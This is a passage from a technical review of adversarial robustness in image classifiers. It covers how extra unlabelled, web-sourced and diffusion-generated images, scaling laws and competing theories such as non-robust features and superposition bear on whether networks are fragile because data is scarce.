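The extra SVHN images added 10.7 points without their labels and 11.1 points with them. These images are easier than the original ones, which probably made the pseudo-labels unusually accurate.

Uesato and colleagues got similar results from far fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and labelling them raised it to 55.5%. On SVHN, 1,000 labelled images gave 66.0%, and adding 60,000 more gave 84.4% without labels and 86.2% with them. The unlabelled images therefore gave 94% of the gain that labelled ones did on CIFAR-10, and 91% on SVHN. The paper gives higher figures, 97.6% and 97.9%, but these appear to be ratios of the final accuracies, which include the accuracy reached without extra images.

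Wrong pseudo-labels did little damage to robustness. When the first network mislabelled 48% of the images, the second was still 6.3 points more robust than the best network trained without unlabelled data. In ordinary training on pseudo-labels, by contrast, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every extra point of label error. According to Uesato and colleagues, the difference arises because the network mainly learns from the extra images to give a stable answer, which it can do even if the answer is wrong.

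The level of detail in the labels may still matter. Xiong and colleagues report that finer labels, such as "cat" and "dog" instead of "animal", may make a network more robust because it can then learn a more compact representation of each class.

### New photographs for CIFAR-10

Both groups also looked for new images in 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the other images don't belong to its ten classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh for everything else, then kept the 50,000 best matches for each of the ten. They removed any image close to a test image.

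| Training | New images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | The same 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

In the last two rows, adding half a million images raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training by about 7 points, but an ordinary network trained with the same images still had no robust accuracy.

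The first 100,000 new images gave about half the gain, so the benefit per image fell quickly. Labels again mattered less than images. With the 500,000 new images, 8,000 labels were enough to beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. Carmon and colleagues also tried two strong forms of data augmentation, which alters existing training images at random. Both improved standard accuracy but barely improved robust accuracy.

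Uesato and colleagues found that a weaker attack can overstate the gain from extra data. When they added 200,000 Tiny Images to the training data, using the same network design as TRADES, robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points under a 20-step attack but by only 0.8 points, from 52.6% to 53.4%, under the much stronger MultiTargeted attack. With 500,000 images it fell to 49.0%, which they attribute to a larger share of irrelevant pictures. A much deeper network trained on the 200,000 images reached 56.3%, but they had no network of that depth trained without the extra images, so some of this gain may come from depth.

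Carmon and colleagues did not use MultiTargeted, so their 7-point gain might also shrink under it. Their other experiment, which used randomised smoothing, does not depend on the choice of attack. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no change to the image below a calculated size can overturn it, whatever the attack. At a budget of 2/255, adding the new images raised the share of test images with a correct and guaranteed answer from 58.6% to 63.8%. This is good evidence of a real gain, although the budget is only a quarter of the usual one.

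### Images from a generator

An image generator can keep making relevant pictures after those in Tiny Images run out. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. The generator makes each picture for a chosen class, which becomes the picture's label.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of synthetic images. The robust accuracies below are AutoAttack results at 8/255. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the basic width, and ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer. An epoch is conventionally 50,000 images, the size of the original training set.

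| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 92.2% | 66.4% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 50 million, with the method of Huang and colleagues | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 95.1% | 72.0% |

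The rise from 55% to 71% can't be attributed to more images alone, because the network and the length of training also change between rows. The three WRN-28-10 rows use the same network, so they partly separate the effect of more images from that of longer training. With 1 million images, training for twice as long added 0.6 points. Using twenty times as many images and training three times as long then added just over 3 more. Longer training alone probably would not have added that much, but the table doesn't show exactly how much each change contributed.

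A million synthetic images also seem to help at least as much as half a million photographs. Carmon and colleagues' network, which used the photographs, had the same WRN-28-10 design and reached 62.5% accuracy under attacks that were probably weaker than AutoAttack. Training recipes had improved since then, so the comparison is only rough.

### What a gain without new photographs says about scarcity

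The generator behind these CIFAR-10 results was trained only on the 50,000 original training images, so its images could add no information about the classes beyond what the originals and the generator's design supplied. Training on the generated images still made the network much more robust, so plain adversarial training must have left some of the useful information in the originals unused.

Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed for robustness in the Gaussian model. The bound also covers methods that train a generator on the data and then a classifier on the generator's output, so synthetic data cannot help when there are fewer real examples than the bound requires. If 55% had been a limit of this kind for CIFAR-10, adding a million synthetic images could not have improved on it.

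This weakens the claim that CIFAR-10 has too few labelled photographs, at least for robust accuracies up to about 71%, but it does not refute the idea that poorly covered regions cause fragility. A generator that has learned how images vary can place new examples between the old ones, which improves coverage if the new examples are good. The learner needed more examples only because it lacked the generator's assumptions about images. Schmidt and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where two fixed filters substituted for many extra digits.

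Synthetic images also act as a regulariser, because a constant supply of new pictures is hard to memorise. Long adversarial training on the original images alone leads to robust overfitting, but the network trained with 1 million synthetic images still improved slightly between 400 and 800 epochs. Both effects probably contribute, and the existing experiments do not separate them.

Huang and colleagues found that the diffusion model is useful for adversarial training even if it generates no images. Their method compares the classifier's representation of an attacked image with the diffusion model's representation of the original image with a little noise added. A small extra network converts the first representation into the format of the second, and training adjusts the classifier so that the two point in similar directions. Without synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.3%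 to 57.7% and standard accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. The gains were smaller when the training data already included millions of synthetic images.

Two further tests suggest that how the diffusion model is trained matters, not only how much data it is trained on. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% of the network trained on 1 million synthetic images without such help. Robust accuracy was 63.6% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, and 64.1% with the generator trained only on CIFAR-10.

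A diffusion model's representations are not very robust on their own, though. Other researchers had reported 46.0% robust accuracy for a classifier trained on top of a frozen diffusion model. The classifier added random noise to its inputs, which can make an attack less effective. When Huang and colleagues averaged over that noise in their attack, robust accuracy dropped to 17.3%.

### The dimension of the representation

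If synthetic images improve coverage, we might expect them to change the network's internal representation. Huang and colleagues measured how many directions of that representation the network uses. They ranked the directions by how much normal images vary along them, kept only the top few, and checked how well the final layer could still classify. The first column of figures gives the number of directions needed to keep 99% of the network's standard accuracy. The second gives the number at which robust accuracy was highest.

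| Training on CIFAR-10 | Directions for standard accuracy | Directions for the best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With diffusion representations | 42 | 22 |
| With synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

Ten equally spaced class centres fit into nine dimensions, so a network that needs only 11 directions has discarded nearly all information except the class. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones. They also suspect that image quality, the usual explanation for why synthetic data helps, may not be the most important factor.

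One remedy lowers the dimensionality of the network's representation from 14 to 11 and the other raises it from 14 to 42, yet both make the network more robust. Low dimensionality therefore cannot be the general reason for robustness.

The second column is more relevant to the question of empty directions. As Huang and colleagues restored more directions, robust accuracy first rose and then fell, while standard accuracy kept recovering. They suggest that attacks disproportionately use the minor directions, in which normal images hardly vary. This would be the same weakness as in the off-manifold directions of the input space, but within the representation. However, the attacked images appear to have been made for the full network. An attacker who knew that the minor directions were gone could target the remaining ones, so removing the minor directions may not be much of a defence.

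### A scaling law for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how far even more images could improve robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset. The networks had 6 million to 316 million parameters, and most of the datasets had 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images, mostly by running a diffusion model for fewer steps.

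They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. Their generators ranged from 35.5 for the worst to 1.65 for the best. If $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID, their main formula for the test loss, with the fitted constants, is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

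A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces the third. Poor images raise the third term, which sets the final limit, and lower the second, so adding more images helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss, $L$, into robust accuracy with a straight line, roughly $1.26 - 0.75L$, which fitted their networks closely. These accuracies are for 40 steps of PGD and are about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack would give. For a network with 300 million parameters, the formula predicts the following.

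| Training images | Robust accuracy with the best generator (FID 1.65) | Robust accuracy with a perfect generator (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 65% | 67% |
| 100 million | 71% | 74% |
| 1 billion | 74% | 79% |
| 10 billion | 76% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 85% |
| Unlimited, with an unlimited network | 84% | 90% |

A perfect generator would be as good as an unlimited supply of new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the last column also estimates what unlimited real data could achieve. Each tenfold increase in images cuts the part of the loss that more data can fix by about 41%, so the gains shrink steadily. The limit with a perfect generator is about 90%.

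The limit is an extrapolation, because no generator in the study had an FID below 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula that models differently how poor image quality limits the benefit of more data. Its lowest possible loss is 0.52, equivalent to about 87% robust accuracy, instead of 0.48. So the plateau could easily be a few points lower, and the formulas don't rule out a new training method changing it.

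The law did lead to better networks. Following it at the previous record's computing budget meant using a smaller network and more images. The resulting network had 79 million parameters and scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million image samples, with one original photograph for every seven synthetic images. The synthetic images came from a pool of 300 million. Its standard accuracy was 93.7%, and its robust accuracy was 73.7%, a record at the time. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

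Going much further would be impractical. Training the 73.7% network took a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is several hundred million times as much computation, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Adversarial training is part of the reason, because with its ten attack steps and extra loss terms, each training step requires about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

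*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study from about the same time, reached a similar conclusion using a scaling law that does not account for data quality. One researcher worked on both studies, so they are not completely independent.

### Images that fool people too

Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix, because the attack changes what the picture shows. Researchers normally assume that any change within the budget does not change the true label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 test images for which AutoAttack fooled their best network.

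Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified every attacked image and rated their confidence. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In one case, the attack had made a horse look like a dog to people.

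Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The network still misclassifies 1,902 valid images, or 19% of the whole test set. Invalid images account for a little over a quarter of its failures on the full test set.

The human results also produced the figure of 90% for human performance. If people would have been right about all the images that did not fool the network, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues point out how close this is to the predicted plateau. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons:

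- The three raters belonged to the research team, and three people are a small sample.
- They made many mistakes on the unmodified pictures too. The published averages imply that they misclassified more than a tenth of them, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.
- The attack targeted one network. Earlier work found that images made to fool a more robust network are more likely to fool people, so a better network would produce a different set of invalid images.

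Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels are at least 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual budget. Invalid images can still exist, because a changed picture of a horse can look like a dog to people while its pixel values remain far from those of every photograph of a dog. The perfectly robust classifier that Yang and colleagues proved exists might therefore sometimes disagree with human judgement.

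Invalid images may also interfere with training. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example in which the weaker ten-step attack used in training made a horse look like a mixture of a horse and a dog, but the image was still labelled as a horse. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Larger pictures and different attacks

Synthetic images help on ImageNet as well. Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet against changes of up to 4/255, with and without 4 million synthetic images. Both networks started from DINOv3, which had already been trained on a much larger image collection, so this experiment does not isolate what ImageNet's own 1.3 million images can provide.

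The last column of the table tests an attack that the networks had not trained against, with an $L_2$ budget of 2.0.

| Network | Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 71.9% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | With 4 million synthetic images | 74.4% | 54.3% | 43.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 73.8% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
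| ViT-B/16 | With 4 million synthetic images | 74.7% | 54.9% | 50.8% |

Both networks gained 3 to 5 points against the attack used in training. ConvNeXt-B also gained 3.5 points against the other attack, but ViT-B/16 lost 2.5, which is more than the variation of about 1 point between training runs. Training on synthetic images does not necessarily cause this loss, because ViT-B/16 rose to 55.8% on the $L_2$ test when Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model's representations.

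On CIFAR-10, the gains carried over better but not completely. Huang and colleagues trained the networks against $L_\infty$ changes of 8/255 and also tested them against $L_2$ changes of length 0.5. An $L_2$ attack of this size can change one pixel value by half of its full range, 16 times the training limit, if it changes almost nothing else. With 20 million synthetic images, the wide residual networks' robust accuracy was 12 points higher against $L_\infty$ attacks than with none, and 8 points higher against $L_2$ attacks. A much larger network, WRN-70-16, trained with 50 million images, gained another 3.4 points against $L_\infty$ attacks but lost half a point against $L_2$ attacks. A modified version of that network did slightly better against $L_\infty$ attacks, at 71.1%, but its $L_2$ accuracy was a further point lower, at 68.7%.

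## How much fragility remains when data is not scarce?

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the scaling experiments trained on 500 million image samples. Under attack, it still misclassified about a quarter of the test images, though some of those no longer matched their labels. More data might eventually remove the other failures, or they might have a different cause. Several rival explanations attribute fragility to something other than a shortage of examples, and they lead to different predictions about the effect of adding data to ordinary training.

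| Explanation | Why small changes fool a network | Predicted effect of more ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | Even a tiny set of errors lies close to most inputs | Slow improvement as the error rate falls |
| Linearity | Many small pixel changes add up | Depends on which weights the data favours |
| Predictive but fragile features | Faint patterns indicate the class, and an attacker can reverse them | None, or heavier reliance on those patterns |
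| Computational hardness | A robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to find | None |
| Superposition | The network packs more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so they interfere | None while it still has to compress |

### Two spheres and unlimited samples

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a classification problem with unlimited training data. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

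They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units for a million steps, using 50 new points at each step. The network saw 50 million different points, so it had no fixed training set to memorise. It made no errors on 20 million test points.

The search for errors used an attack that stays on the data manifold. The attack takes a gradient step that raises the loss, then rescales the point back onto its original sphere, so the true label cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18. That is very close for this space, since the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart.

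The same training in fewer than 100 dimensions gave networks on which the attack found no errors. So did a different kind of network in 500 dimensions. The hidden units of this "quadratic network" square their inputs. After a rotation of the coordinates, the network computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

and answers "outer sphere" if the total is above 1. On the inner sphere the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, and on the outer sphere they add up to 1.69. The network is therefore perfect exactly when every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1.

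With an unlimited supply of points, training found a perfect quadratic network. With a fixed set of one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. (A figure caption gives 394.)

Wrong coefficients can still give right answers. In an invented example, 250 coefficients are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4, all of them wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, so its total is about 0.8 and it is classified correctly. An error occurs only if three-quarters of the squared length falls in the first group. This happens by chance for about one point in $10^{17}$, but an attacker can cause it by moving a typical point a distance of 0.26.

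More data removed the quadratic network's fragility, so a shortage of data had caused it. Fifty million examples were not enough to remove the ReLU network's fragility, although the same number was enough for a better-suited model.

The data could still be called scarce because it covered the spheres poorly. In 500 dimensions, a random test point is about 1.2 away from the nearest of 25 million training points on its sphere, so errors at 0.18 lie in poorly covered regions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the spheres under-sampled for this reason. But no feasible dataset could cover a 500-dimensional sphere at that scale, and the quadratic network did not need such coverage, so the kind of model determined whether poor coverage led to errors.

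### Why rare errors can be close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every model trained on the spheres. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The proof has three steps.

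1. For a given share of the sphere, the error region that stays furthest from other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut.
2. Any one coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. A cap with share μ therefore starts at a height of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$ above the equator.
3. Nearly all points are close to the equator, so this height is roughly their distance from the cap.

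A cap covering 1% of the surface of an ordinary globe reaches 11 degrees from its pole, while one covering 1% of a sphere in 500 dimensions reaches 84 degrees.

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 0.41 |

The researchers compared this limit with 60 networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited number. For every network that made enough errors to count, the average distance was close to the limit. More data can therefore make such networks harder to fool, but only at the slow rate in the table.

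The theorem doesn't fully explain the first ReLU network, though, because that network's errors were closer than the theorem requires. Errors have to be as close as 0.18 only if a network misclassifies about 3 points in 100,000, and this network made no errors on 10 million inner points.

### Do real images face the same limit?

The spheres are one case of a more general argument from concentration of measure. Shafahi and colleagues, and Fawzi and colleagues, made versions of it around the same time. As Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) summarise it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, for certain data distributions any decision boundary passes close to a large share of inputs, so no classifier can withstand small changes. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Fawzi and colleagues' theorem applies even to classifiers that make no errors on normal inputs. If photographs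 had a distribution like this, neither data nor regularisation could make a network robust.

Fragility does not appear to be unavoidable on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues put a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, and treated everything beyond it as the errors of a hypothetical classifier. This region contained 1% of the digits, yet the average distance to it was 6.59. A convolutional network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry therefore allows a classifier that is about as accurate but whose nearest errors are, on average, about five times as far away.

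They then put the boundary across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The region beyond it contained only about 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance to that region was 0.084. A test set contains almost no points from an error region of this kind, yet an attacker can reach it very easily. The off-manifold errors of two-layer ReLU networks are similar. The spheres have no low-variance directions, because their points vary equally in every direction.

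Ilyas and colleagues object more simply that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has reached 74% at the usual perturbation budget, so any limit that concentration places on robust accuracy must be higher than that. Concentration may still account for some of the remaining failures.

### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. As with the linear classifiers earlier, the worst change shifts a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $\varepsilon m d$ for $d$ weights of average size $m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they shift the score by only about $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$. The table uses $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, or one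 grey level.

| Pixel values | Change in score under attack | Typical change from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 5.9 | 0.015 |

In a two-class model, a change of 5.9 in the log-odds can turn 95% confidence in the right answer into 95% confidence in the wrong one. Each pixel contributes only a tiny part of that change.

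The best evidence for this account is that a one-step attack that treats the network as linear works well. It made an ImageNet network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, and it gave a convolutional network an error of 87% on CIFAR-10. A plain linear classifier had an error of 99.9% on attacked MNIST digits, so depth does not cause the problem. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear, had an error of 55.4% on attacked digits and very low confidence in its mistakes. However, Goodfellow and colleagues note that such networks don't generalise well.

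But linearity in many dimensions is not enough to produce fragility. The sum in the table grows with $d$ only if the weights stay the same size, and the correct signal may grow as well. If we copy each pixel of an image four times and keep the same weights, the attack's effect and the score it has to overcome both quadruple. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for half-black and half-white images had 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues add that some adversarial examples for deep networks lie where the network is not locally linear, and that making classifiers less linear has not made them more robust.

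Under the linear account, extra data may or may not make a classifier robust. More examples make a linear classifier robust in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, but not in their model with two-valued pixels once the allowed perturbation is moderate. A linear classifier adds up the effects of small changes across its inputs, but the data determines whether its weights leave it vulnerable to them.

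### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial changes exploit real information about the classes. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+r)\Big] > 0.$$

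A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified inputs but can fail when those inputs are perturbed. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for relying on such a feature, because it improves accuracy on unmodified test sets.

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, they built training sets in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
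2. For each training image, choose a new class and make a small adversarial change that causes the network to predict it.
3. Store the changed image with the new class as its label, so that what looks like a dog may carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

In one version, the new class was chosen at random. In the other, every image of a class received the label of the next class in the list. Restricted ImageNet had nine classes here and CIFAR-10 has ten, so guessing would score about 10%.

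| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, labels of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. A network that learned from the visible shapes in that training set would mislabel nearly every test image, because every dog shape in the set was labelled as the next class. The network scored 43.7% because it also learned the barely visible patterns added by the attack, which also occur in normal images of the labelled class.

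This helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, even between those that Szegedy and colleagues trained on different halves of MNIST. Two samples from the same distribution contain the same faint patterns, so separate networks learn them, and an attacker who reverses them in an image can fool both networks. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

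Another experiment altered the training images so that only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained predictive. Ordinary training on these images instead of the originals raised robust accuracy from 4% to 48% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, and from 0% to 22% at a budget of 0.5. The altered set had the same number of images as the original and contained less information about the classes. Adversarial training on the originals gave much higher robust accuracy, 82% and 71% at the same two budgets.

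Ilyas and colleagues say that if fragility came only from too little data, as in the Gaussian model, the relabelling result would occur only if the attacker were strong enough to make robust classification impossible. That seems too strong. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, a classifier built from one input is accurate but fragile, and 16 inputs make it robust. Suppose we use the fragile classifier to attack 10,000 fresh inputs towards random labels at ε = 0.5, then average them under those labels. The resulting classifier gets over 99% of normal inputs right, because the attack copies the fragile classifier's noisy but still useful weights into the new data. So the relabelling experiment proves that adversarial changes carry predictive information, but a shortage of data could still partly explain why they work.

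### Why more of the same data strengthens these patterns

Suppose an image has one robust feature, such as a clear outline, and 1,000 faint ones. The robust feature gives the right class 90% of the time, with or without an attack. Each faint feature averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1, and an attacker can shift each by 0.2. The table shows a classifier that learns its weights for the faint features by averaging the training examples.

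| Training examples | Standard accuracy from the faint features | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | under 0.2% |
| 100 | 98.7% | under 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | under 0.2% |

With 10 examples, the faint features are less reliable than the outline. With 10,000, they are far more reliable, so a model trained for accuracy will rely on them almost completely. The extra examples remove the noise from the weights, but the model stays fragile because the attacker can shift each feature by more than the class does. Chen and colleagues found the same condition in their work on robust and standard models.

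Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two Gaussian classes. The best ordinary fit uses the true class averages and the true spread of the data, and its fragility depends only on how that spread compares with the attacker's measure of distance. Unlimited data would give exactly this fit. Changing the data could still help. If we collected images in which a faint pattern no longer went with the class, ordinary training would stop using it. Adversarial training does something similar by reversing the pattern in the training images.

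### How general are the fragile features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these patterns are broadly useful. They made one set of images containing only the features used by an ordinary network and another containing only those used by an adversarially trained one. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from training on the original images.

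On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 0.67 and 0.13. The non-robust features worked well mainly when training used labels. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

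Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts specific to a training method. This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim but does not refute it. A shortcut that predicts labels on new images is enough to make a classifier fragile, and using it would still lower the training loss if there were more labelled images.

They also found that ordinary training on "robust" images gives little protection against AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 12% in one $L_\infty$ test at 4/255 and under 4% in another. Part of the difference from the earlier results comes from the budget, because a change of 4/255 to every CIFAR-10 pixel value has an $L_2$ length of 0.87, well above the earlier budget of 0.5. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, their best result was 19%, close to the 22% that Ilyas and colleagues reported.

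Some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. The same images can therefore have both adversarial examples that use predictive patterns and ones that do not.

### When the obstacle is computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proposed a different reason why more data might not help. In their theoretical models, a robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much computation. As Ilyas and colleagues describe the construction, every input contains a faint signal that reveals its label. An ordinary learner can use this signal to classify perfectly, but an attacker can erase or reverse it. A robust learner therefore has to use the rest of the input, where finding the correct rule is computationally infeasible even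 with more examples.

This proof uses specially designed data, and there is little sign that it describes image benchmarks. The adversarially trained network that Yang and colleagues tested was robust on most of its CIFAR-10 training images, so the algorithm could fit robust answers without great difficulty. Finding a rule that gives robust answers on new images could still be hard, so their result weakens the hardness explanation but doesn't rule it out.

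### Features that share directions

A layer with 20 units can represent only 20 features at right angles to each other. If it has to store 100, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it works when only a few features are active at once, as is usual in natural inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks become easier to attack as they store more features per dimension, but drew no firm conclusion about how much this matters in practice.

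An attack can add up the effects of these overlaps, just as it adds up the effects of small pixel changes. Suppose each pair of the 100 features has an overlap of magnitude 0.2. Activating one unrelated feature by 0.05 changes the reading of a target feature by 0.01. Activating all 99 others by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the changes add up, shifts the reading by about 1, as much as switching on the target itself.

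Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks of this size to compress and rebuild artificial inputs. As features became rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack, apart from a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In the networks they compared, overlaps between features were about twice as large without it.

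Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could predict the attacks themselves. Their network squeezes evidence for $k$ classes through a layer with $m$ dimensions. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input to that layer, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions the network uses to read out the current and target classes, the best small change has the direction

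$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. An attack then had to change which class actually had the most evidence.

This account also explains why attacks made for one network can work on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data fixed the arrangement. More data with the same correlations would probably not reduce that transfer.

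The evidence from image networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. These autoencoders rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could not reduce superposition directly in these networks, so they could not test whether doing so improves robustness.

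Huang and colleagues found that synthetic images made adversarially trained ImageNet networks more robust and their activations easier to rebuild. That would link more data to less superposition. But in their CIFAR-10 tests, synthetic images also reduced the number of directions a network needs for classification, and a simpler representation may be easier to rebuild for that reason alone. This cannot fully explain the results, because training with diffusion representations also made activations easier to rebuild on ImageNet, although it increased the number of directions on CIFAR-10.

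A result from Stevinson and colleagues complicates the case for stronger regularisation. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay and counted the directions that held 95% of the variation in the representation. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the count fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the pattern of overlaps between features and the pattern of the attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can thus remove leftover weights in empty directions while crowding the features that remain. The correlation describes how attacks work, not how often they succeed, so it does not show that the networks became easier to fool.

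### Which explanations compete with scarcity

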